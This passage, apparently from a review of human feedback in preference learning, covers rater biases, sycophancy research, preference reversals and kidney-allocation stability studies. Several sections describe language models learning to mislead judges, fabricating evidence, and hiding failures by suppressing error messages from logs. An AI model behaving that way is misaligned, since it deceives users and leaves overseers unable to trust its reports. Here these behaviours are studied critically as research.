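The predictions differ if the conversation continues, as it does after a clarifying question. Suppose the question is worth 1 and leads to an answer worth 5. A direct answer is worth 3, and the user then leaves. A judge who goes by partial return compares 1 with 3 and will probably choose the direct answer (88 per cent), while one who goes by regret compares 6 (1 + 5) with 3 and will probably choose the question (95 per cent).

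This would be a good experiment if somebody had taught the judges those values. Otherwise, if most people choose the clarifying question, their choice fits two explanations. An algorithm that assumes partial return will infer that they like being asked questions, while one that assumes regret will infer that they expect a better answer later.

Judgements of correctness are easier to test. If a judge says a program works but it fails its tests, we can tell the judge is wrong without knowing how much they value working programs.

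### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between judges is the simplest check to run because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python experience to decide whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the programs worked.

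If the verdicts had only correctness in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.49², or 0.24. The students must have shared something else. In a pilot study, they had typically tested each program with two or three simple inputs and avoided complicated ones. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, so the students agreed partly because they relied on simple inputs.

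Adding judges does not help when a misleading answer makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right. If five judges each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If a misleading answer lowers each judge's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

### Repeated, reversed and circular comparisons

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures random error by asking the same person twice. Reversing the order of the replies can also reveal a preference for a position on the screen. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose reply A when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is A's advantage from its content, and half their difference, 0.49, is its advantage from coming first. Without the position effect, about 71 per cent would choose A.

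Many researchers now routinely guard against position effects, at least when the judges are language models. Liu and colleagues randomise the order of the replies, and Horter and colleagues have their model judge each pair in both orders. Neither precaution would reveal whether a judge prefers the more confident reply regardless of its position.

Cycles are a third kind of inconsistency. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. A single cycle is weak evidence of circular preferences, because someone who tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons will produce one a quarter of the time. A group's majority choices can also form a cycle when every member is consistent. If three people rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Researchers would need to find the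 same cycle repeatedly in one person's answers to show that individuals have circular preferences.

Liu and colleagues expect preference cycles mainly when answers are nearly tied, when a question has several good answers, or when groups of annotators hold different views. They use language models and reward models to find and filter contradictory labels, but do not report how many cycles there are. Xing's evidence of inconsistency in Chatbot Arena also came from pooled votes.

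Even the simple repeat test is unavailable for feedback from users themselves, which is a growing source. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two replies to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that these users know what they wanted better than any hired judge, but have no incentive to answer carefully. The company cannot require users to answer twice, or add test questions with known answers to the ones they ask.

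Cai and Li propose taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The chance that the user chooses the stronger model is then

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose a user chooses the stronger model 60 per cent of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless, with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. To tell these apart, Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. In their main analysis, they assume that μ is the same for every user. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter replies would then look inattentive, and the filter could discard their answers for being unusual.

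### Confident answers hide their errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest early evidence that judges miss errors. The study used 900 texts, mostly written by language models, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

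That result alone could reflect a question gap, because the first group had to imagine how happy they would be with the answer, and people can be happy with an answer that contains a mistake. But they may also have failed to notice the mistakes, and a second experiment suggests this often happens.

For this experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers, using hidden instructions to make some sound cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves as a stand-in for experts. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

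| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| **No instruction** | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| **Assertive** | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers marked fewer answers as wrong when the style was more assertive, whereas the researchers marked more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so we cannot be confident that assertive answers contained twice as many errors as cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither problem could easily explain a gap as large as 2.2 against 24.6 per cent.

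This looks like a knowledge gap, because the crowdworkers were asked to find errors and had the means to do so. But they had little time. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for several kinds of error.

General impressions also affected specific judgements. When Hosking and colleagues placed an answer under the wrong question, crowdworkers were more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though its facts were the same. Looking for errors also affected general impressions, since people who had just done so gave quality scores that matched those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Scores therefore depend on what the judge has recently been thinking about, much as they depended on the display in the delivery experiments.

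Crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.94 for refusals. This doesn't show that their judgements were correct, because they could all have overlooked the same errors.

More recent evidence on style comes from reward models, which learn to predict judges' preferences. RM-Bench, one of the tests that Liu and colleagues use, pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error. A leading reward model from 2024 picked the correct answer 71.9 per cent of the time when the styles were similar. When the wrong answer had the better style, it picked the correct one only 42.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on carefully filtered comparisons, scored 95.0 and 86.5 per cent in the same two conditions. Better data can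 evidently reduce the effect of style. But the older model's data mixed people's choices with labels from software, so we cannot tell from its score how much of the effect came from people.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please users without being right by telling them what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people preferred such answers, using 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then used logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features.

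The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful answers. Each feature changed the chance of a choice by at most about six percentage points, all else being equal.

Some of this effect is probably harmless. A user who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference, and the better answer matches it. The feature combines matching a user's preferences with agreeing with them about facts, so its effect cannot be treated as an error rate.

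Sharma and colleagues looked at errors more directly, using 266 common misconceptions that they wrote or collected. For each one, they prepared an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and another that convincingly agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often for misconceptions that a language model had rated as more plausible.

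The researchers deliberately made the comparison hard by choosing, for each agreeable answer, the one a reward model rated most appealing out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeable answers did not flatter them. When they chose the false answer, it was most likely because it convinced them. People whose own opinions were at stake might do worse, or might do better because they knew more about the subject.

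Training on such judgements had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues selected among an assistant's answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so people's preferences could not have been its only source.

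Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, have since tested for sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, while every version with further training did so to some extent. Further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result narrows down when sycophancy appears but does not show that judges caused it.

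It is also unclear how much users mind sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which evaluates how people perceive the answers. If a user asks for comments on a first poem, one reader may see a warm reply as flattery and another as ordinary kindness. That ambiguity does not arise when a warm reply confirms a false belief about a medicine.

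### Do judges approve more wrong answers after training?

If judges have predictable blind spots, training a model on their approval might teach it to exploit those blind spots. Wen and colleagues tested this on reading questions and programs. They recruited 35 people for the reading task, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each person saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and a language model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

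The researchers compared judgements of 250 questions before and after they trained the models by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences collected in Chatbot Arena. For programs, they based the reward on the two easiest tests, as a proxy for the students' habits.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
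|---|---|---|
| **Reading, specific reward** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Reading, general reward** | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues found that training language models on feedback raised judges' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but made the models barely more accurate. The trained models invented or selected evidence to support wrong answers. The models also wrote programs that were harder to read and that failed only on tests the judges did not think to run.

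The explanation for this change is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported serious bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute the general idea that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but the size of the increases in the table is no longer a good guide to the effects of ordinary training.

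The evidence that people misjudged answers is stronger than the evidence for what made their judgements worse. Whatever produced the answers given after reinforcement learning, people read them and approved many that were wrong. Bugs in the reinforcement learning could not have affected the models' answers from before that training. People still misjudged about two in five of those earlier answers to the reading questions and nearly a third of the earlier programs, although they were trying to be right and earned more when they were. A question gap is unlikely to explain these errors, because people were explicitly asked about correctness.

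These error rates apply to people in a hurry. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so a judge would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. Most must have skimmed or searched. The answers counted as right came from people who had no time limit, so the questions were not beyond human judgement. Developers who collect quick judgements of long documents can expect similar errors, though perhaps not at the same rate.

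### Failures that the judge cannot see

More time does not help a judge who lacks the evidence. Suppose an assistant has to install a program on a user's computer, and the judge sees only a log of what happened. A working installation is worth 4, a failed one is worth 0, and half of all attempts fail.

One version of the assistant leaves error messages on, another switches them off, and both fail at the task. The first log shows an error, so the judge gives it a score of 0. The second log shows no errors. If the judge thinks that 90 per cent of logs without errors come from successful attempts, the judge gives the second log a score of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. With β = 1, the judge has a 97 per cent chance of preferring the assistant that hid its failure.

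This judge gives the open assistant an average score of 1.8, because half its logs are clean and half show errors. The assistant that hides its errors always produces clean logs, so it averages 3.6. The true average score for both is 2. Training on the judge's answers will therefore favour hiding errors, even though the judge reads every log correctly.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical analysis of two ways training can go wrong when the judge sees only part of what happened. The assistant may make its performance look better than it is, or it may go to unnecessary trouble to look good, for instance by filling the log with reassuring checks that waste the user's time.

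Telling the judge that the second assistant has switched off its error messages would help. The judge would then learn nothing from that assistant's clean logs, and its score would fall to 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the judge also knows that the first assistant's clean logs can be trusted, the first assistant's average score is also 2, so hiding errors no longer raises the score, but doesn't lower it either. To reward the assistant for admitting failure, the developer would have to look at more than the log, for example by trying to run the program.

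Hidden failures are a problem for every preference model that assumes people know what they are judging, including Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return. An algorithm could in principle account for judges' mistakes about what happened, but it would need information about what each judge saw and how they interpreted it. This is harder when an assistant works over many steps, because judges are likely to see a summary, which the assistant may have written.

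### Time, tools and expertise

Experts usually know more than crowdworkers, take longer and have better ways to check. Liu and colleagues partly separated the effect of tools from the other differences. They had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, trained a reward model on each set, and averaged each model's scores on a group of standard tests.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
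|---|---|---|
| **No new labels** | 71.0 | |
| **The conversation and two replies** | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| **Also a description of what a good reply needs** | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| **Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure** | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgements is smaller than that, so it may have come from the pairs rather than the labels. The 3.2-point gain is too large to explain this way, but the experiment does not show which tool mattered most or how much of the gain came from the procedure.

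A second comparison measures how often different methods agree with the labels that annotators produced using tools. People without language-model help agreed with those labels on 81 per cent of objective pairs and 76 per cent of subjective ones. For language models alone, the figures were 75 and 63 per cent. For people and language models together, they were 87 and 77 per cent, rising to 93 and 84 per cent when the software also looked up similar examples that people had already labelled.

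These figures are better evidence that tools change people's judgements than that tools make those judgements correct. The reference labels came from people who had used similar tools, which gave methods that used them an advantage. If a search engine returned the same false claim to the people being tested and the people who supplied the reference labels, they would agree and both be wrong. The 19 per cent figure for unaided people on objective questions is therefore not necessarily their error rate.

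The case for tools is stronger for mathematics and code, because annotators can check directly whether a program runs. Liu and colleagues found that their annotators could not judge some pairs without specialist knowledge, and that language models with tools were the only practical alternative to paying experts. The annotators remained responsible for the final decision, and anyone who relies on a language model's check still has to know when it is good enough.

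### When a preference is only a preference

Hosking and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. People may be biased towards anything that looks thorough, or they may be judging sensibly, since a longer guide to fixing a tap may include a step that a shorter one leaves out. Some people also enjoy detail.

Whether preferring a longer answer is an error depends on the goal. Suppose two guides to fixing a tap contain the same correct steps, but one is twice as long. Someone asked which they prefer can choose the longer one without making a mistake. But if they are asked which would let them fix the tap sooner, that choice is wrong if the longer guide takes more time to use. Researchers could test this by giving each guide to a different group of people and timing the repairs.

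A preference for answers that sound confident or agree with the rater can likewise be a taste or a mistake. Preferring the more assertive of two equally correct answers is a matter of taste, but missing a false claim because of its assertive tone is a mistake, at least for a developer who wants correct answers. A preference for the better-styled answer can count as a mistake in RM-Bench only because each test pair has a right answer.

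Automatic corrections for bias have the same problem. An algorithm that removed every preference for length would make assistants more concise, even for people who wanted detail.

### Written rules and ambiguous pairs

Developers often give annotators written principles, such as preferring the more helpful, honest and harmless reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators have substantial discretion in interpreting these principles and that their judgements often differ.

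Suppose a user asks whether a novel is ready to send to publishers. One reply praises its promise and suggests two changes. The other says it is not ready and lists ten. One judge may prefer the first reply as more helpful, because the writer will act on it, while another may prefer the second as more honest. Both have followed the principle, and their disagreement does not show that either judged badly, because the principle does not specify how to weigh helpfulness against honesty.

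More detailed rules give annotators less room to disagree. In Liu and colleagues' project, language models wrote a guideline for each pair, and annotators gave a sample of the guidelines an average rating of 4.03 out of 5. But someone still has to decide what each guideline should favour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure, which asks annotators to follow set criteria instead of stating their own preferences, may miss minority views.

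They also report that many pairs were extremely ambiguous. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both replies asked for clarification in slightly different words. Annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any they could not decide. In early experiments that Liu and colleagues describe as incomplete, mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as the format of the text.

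Discarding ambiguous pairs makes sense for training but makes people look more consistent than they are. If two judges agree on 95 per cent of clear pairs and 50 per cent of ambiguous ones, and a quarter of all pairs are ambiguous, they agree on about 84 per cent overall. Discarding the ambiguous pairs raises that figure to 95 per cent without any improvement in their judgement.

The discarded pairs are also the most likely to reveal a value gap. An annotator may have failed to choose because the replies were practically identical, the question needed an expert, or the annotator had no settled view about what mattered more. If a dataset records only the final choices, developers cannot tell which reason applied. They could learn more by keeping the undecided pairs and asking annotators why they could not choose.

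## Surveys and interviews on what stakeholders value

Most real questions, unlike the delivery game, don't come with a stated value for each outcome. When a judge weighs a frank reply against a kind one, or one patient's need for a kidney against another's, an algorithm can learn what matters only if the judge already has a view and that view is the one that should count. Psychologists have doubted the first condition for more than fifty years.

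### Two bets and two rankings

In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

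The two bets, a safe one and a long shot, are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. An algorithm will rank the safe bet first if it learns from choices, but the long shot first if it learns from prices. Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money.

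Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the chance of losing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced about two thirds of preference reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth to circular preferences (*The Causes of Preference Reversal*, 1990).

Slovic concluded more broadly in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no answer ready and build one when asked, from whatever the question makes prominent. Everybody in these experiments would rather win $16 than $4, but they may lack a settled rate for trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Algorithms that learn from comparisons are meant to estimate such rates.

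### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many economists accept that people's answers contain mistakes but think a stable preference lies beneath the errors. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They expect the two to diverge when people passively accept a default, face complex options, have little experience, respond to marketing, or choose between present and future. Researchers can study choices made under better conditions, such as those of experienced people, or estimate the errors and correct for them, as a reward-learning algorithm with an error model does.

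On this view, the person who asked $6 for the long shot made a mistake. Explaining the average payoff could help them correct it, and their price would then agree with their choice.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject the idea that removing errors of reasoning reveals a person's true preferences. They argue that this idea assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are distorted by the person's faulty psychology. Their example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. A customer who reasons perfectly and has all the relevant information might still want the cake more when it is at the front, because its position can affect desire without causing an error of reasoning. Removing every such error therefore need not leave one preference that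 holds however the food is arranged.

The argument refutes the claim that a single true preference must exist, but it can't show that none does. Whether one exists depends on the person and the question. Researchers can partly test this, as they could with the household robot and the plates, by checking whether two ways of asking lead to the same trade-off once people have had time and practice. If the trade-offs match, it is at least useful to assume a stable value, though people may only have learned to be consistent. If they differ, the developer has to use something other than the answers to decide which method to believe.

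### The same patients, ten times

A more modest requirement is that people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with decisions about kidney transplants. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

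The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, after the researchers excluded anyone who had given fewer than half of the 600 answers. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured whichever patient they chose more often. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would average about 59 per cent.

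Average stability was at least 99 per cent on pairs where nearly everybody agreed. The table gives the results for the second study's three controversial pairs.

| Pair | Answers favouring patient A | Average stability | Time for a person's usual answer | Time for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| **Second** | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
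| **Third** | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

In the second pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Judging by the average stability and its spread, two answers from the same person to this pair would agree about 80 per cent of the time. That is higher than the 68 per cent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people compared a language model's answers, but people who see a pair twenty times may remember their earlier answers.

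Haste does not seem to explain the changes. People took longer over their unusual answers, and average stability was much the same when the researchers left out the quickest responses. Stability was correlated with how close the two patients were, according to weights that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to each person's choices (a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial pairs). The logistic rule predicts this, so the results are compatible with stable values and some random error, but they are equally compatible with people having no settled trade-off and working out a new answer each time.

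A retest would also miss preference reversals, since someone could choose the safe bet over the long shot but price the long shot higher in every session.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6 per cent of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73.4 per cent of the time. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the same-person models used only one session each and so were less precise than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. For a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, agreement between sessions was only 88.6 per cent, so more than half of the apparent disagreement between one person's sessions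 could come from fitting models to sixty answers.

### A change of mind or noise?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) investigated why people's answers change. Participants compared pairs of patients described by eight features, in up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those 404 departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. People who leave a study early may be less consistent than those who stay, so these figures may be too low for the general public.

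Some people seemed to base their later choices on fewer features, while others changed in no clear direction. Models trained on people's choices made 5 to 16 per cent more errors for those whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for the stable group.

Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. But the two can look the same in a list of choices. A person who stops counting past crimes may have decided that a hospital should not punish people, or may have grown bored and stopped reading that line. Asking the person why, or asking again after a rest, would help to distinguish the two.

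Developers could instead discard inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, where a person responds without having an opinion, to genuine preferences. In two sets of feedback for language models, they found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

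Those effects are large enough to make it hard to treat inconsistency as noise that averages out, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. In the larger kidney study, people whose choices depended on more features made less stable choices, so filtering for consistency could favour judges who apply one simple rule over those who try to consider everything.

### What people say when they explain

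Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision. Each person imagined serving on a hospital committee, discussed which features should matter, and then judged three pairs of patients aloud. The researchers built the first pair around two features the person had called relevant. The other two came from Boerstler and colleagues' work, where many people had changed their answers.

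The standard model in this field gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weighted features for each patient, and puts the difference between patients' totals into the logistic rule. Several participants did something like this, awarding points to each patient. But half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One saw no reason to distinguish between patients with one and two dependents, because the loss to a single child was already enormous. Some counted years on the waiting list only when the wait approached the point at which patients on dialysis often die. Others counted dependents only if they were young.

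Suppose a person adds 2 to the score of any patient with dependents, however many there are. With β = 1, this person prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with none 88 per cent of the time, and prefers two to none equally often, but splits evenly between two and one. If each comparison is equally common, the best-fitting version of the standard model adds about 0.9 for each dependent. It therefore predicts that the person will prefer one dependent to none 71 per cent of the time, and two to one equally often. More answers will not correct this, because the model cannot represent the person's rule.

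Boerstler and colleagues' results are at most weak evidence against the interviews. Their regression fitted no better when they added each patient's raw features to the differences between patients, but raw features in a linear formula can't represent a threshold either. Their more flexible models predicted about nine in ten of people's choices, which suggests that the misfit may matter little for ordinary pairs of patients. It would matter more for an unusual patient, or for someone who wanted to know why the system had refused them a kidney.

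Some participants were also still forming their views during the interviews. Four of the 20 changed an opinion they had already expressed. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information might change their decision. If people fill in missing facts differently on different days, their answers will vary even when their values stay the same.

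Spoken reasons also have limits, because people may invent them after choosing, and an interviewer who asks for a reason may change what the person thinks. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but none of those questioned further could say precisely what the weights were. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would recommend. The researchers found that what people said while deciding was more informative than their later descriptions of how they decide.

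### Easy cases can refute a formula

The most useful comparisons for an algorithm are between patients whom people find hard to rank. If everybody agrees that a patient who would gain twenty years of life should come before an otherwise identical patient who would gain five, the answer reveals little about how many years of life outweigh a longer wait. Close calls reveal more about that trade-off, but people are also least likely to give the same answer when asked about them again.

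Easy cases are still useful for checking an existing reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used them to check published reward functions for training self-driving cars. Almost anyone would rank completing a journey above staying safely parked, and staying parked above crashing on the way, but several of the functions ranked the crash above staying parked.

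A function can rank the three outcomes correctly and still accept absurd risks. Suppose a completed journey is worth 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −90. If c is the chance of a crash, driving is better than staying parked whenever

10(1 − c) − 90c > 0

which holds for any c below 0.1. A car trained on this function would rather set off than stay at home even if it crashed on one journey in eleven. To make one crash in a million journeys the limit, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated such limits for the published functions. Even the most cautious function accepted far more crashes than they estimated for drunk teenage drivers.

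The designers presumably did not want this. They chose numbers that seemed reasonable and helped the car to learn, without working out what the numbers implied about risk. The mistake could be found without a survey, using only the confident judgement that a crash is worse than staying parked. But that judgement is not enough to set the penalty, because it is consistent with both 1,000 and 10 million.

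### Feedback as a survey

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because developers select people, question them and combine their answers. They also compare it to content moderation, because the answers help to determine what a system may say. They find that current methods fall short as surveys in four respects: whether the questions measure the intended concept, which population the raters represent, how developers combine the answers, and how they interpret them.

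Developers instruct raters in advance on what good behaviour means, then describe the results as human preferences. Like the participants in the delivery game, the raters have been taught part of the reward, so high agreement may mean only that they have learned the instructions well.

Survey researchers have long had ways to find out what their questions measure, and some apply directly to preference learning. They can repeat some questions after a delay, as the kidney studies did, or vary the wording or format at random. In the grid tasks, new wording sometimes shifted people's answers, and the two bets show that format can matter even more. A developer could ask half the raters to compare two replies and the other half to score each reply separately. If the two methods rank the replies differently, a single reward function cannot account for both sets of answers.

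The third check is to compare the answers with evidence from another method. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does this with PRISM, a public dataset of people's survey answers about what they want from AI and their ratings of actual replies. People's relative priorities matched the overall profile of attributes in their judgements of replies, but the average match between those priorities and text features used as stand-ins for the attributes was close to zero. Requests about length matched better, and tracked how much weight people gave to length.

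A plausible explanation for this contrast is that length is the same property whether a person judges it or a program counts the words, whereas someone who values "factuality" rewards replies that seem factual to them. A survey answer can therefore accurately describe what a person thinks they are rewarding but still be a poor guide to what the chosen text contains.

Unreliable measurement also makes two methods look less alike. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

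√(r₁ × r₂)

If two methods have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the expected correlation between their results is at most about 0.55, even if both measure exactly the same value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that estimates of what each individual rewards were hard to reproduce from short histories, so some weak relationships were to be expected. Developers therefore need the retest results before they can interpret the comparison.

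### Whose judgement?

Few stakeholders, the people affected by a system's decisions, take part in these studies, so even reliable survey results may not reflect what stakeholders value. The participants in the kidney surveys came from online panels and had no stake in the outcome. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might give different answers, and that those answers might be unstable for different reasons.

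There is some evidence that stakeholders' views depend on their role. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists prioritised health factors and preferred to leave social factors to policymakers. They also cite Krütli and colleagues, who found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured significantly different policies for allocating organs. An algorithm trained on only one of these groups would learn the policy that group favours, however carefully its members answered.

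The difference is sharpest when a judge is indifferent between the options. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a judge who sees two patients as equally deserving may choose one today and the other tomorrow without being inconsistent. But the patients care about the outcome, and they might reasonably ask for a lottery, which treats them equally, rather than a prediction of whom the judge would have chosen.

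Affected people know things that hired judges do not, such as what another two years of dialysis would be like, but they also have interests to protect. A patient who has waited seven years has a reason to favour waiting time, and a newly diagnosed parent has a reason to favour dependents. Hired judges don't have these interests at stake, but they have their own leanings. Some of the interview participants worried that they valued dependents because they were parents themselves. They hoped that an AI would be more objective, but an AI trained on their answers would learn the same leaning.

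Patients are better placed to judge how bad an outcome is, while people without a personal stake may be better placed to decide how to divide a scarce resource. A developer who collects both kinds of answer and keeps them separate can at least see where they conflict.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Standard reward learning pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward function, as though a single person had made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who is judging or which of two goals they had in mind.

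Suppose 70 per cent of users slightly prefer recipe A to recipe B, with a difference in value of 1, and the other 30 per cent strongly prefer B, with a difference of 10, because A would make them ill. With β = 1, the first group chooses A 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. A wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the algorithm ranks it first, but the average difference in value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 in favour of B. People who already choose B almost every time can't choose it much more often, however strongly they prefer it, so the comparisons don't show how much is at stake for the minority.

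Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling this way is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it would beat the others on average. Suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the other replies 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent. B therefore comes first, although most people prefer A. A would have come first if C had not been included, even though nobody ranks C first.

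B may be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But nobody chose this rule, and whoever selects the replies for comparison can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each reply, so that the developer can treat a wide range as a sign of possible conflict.

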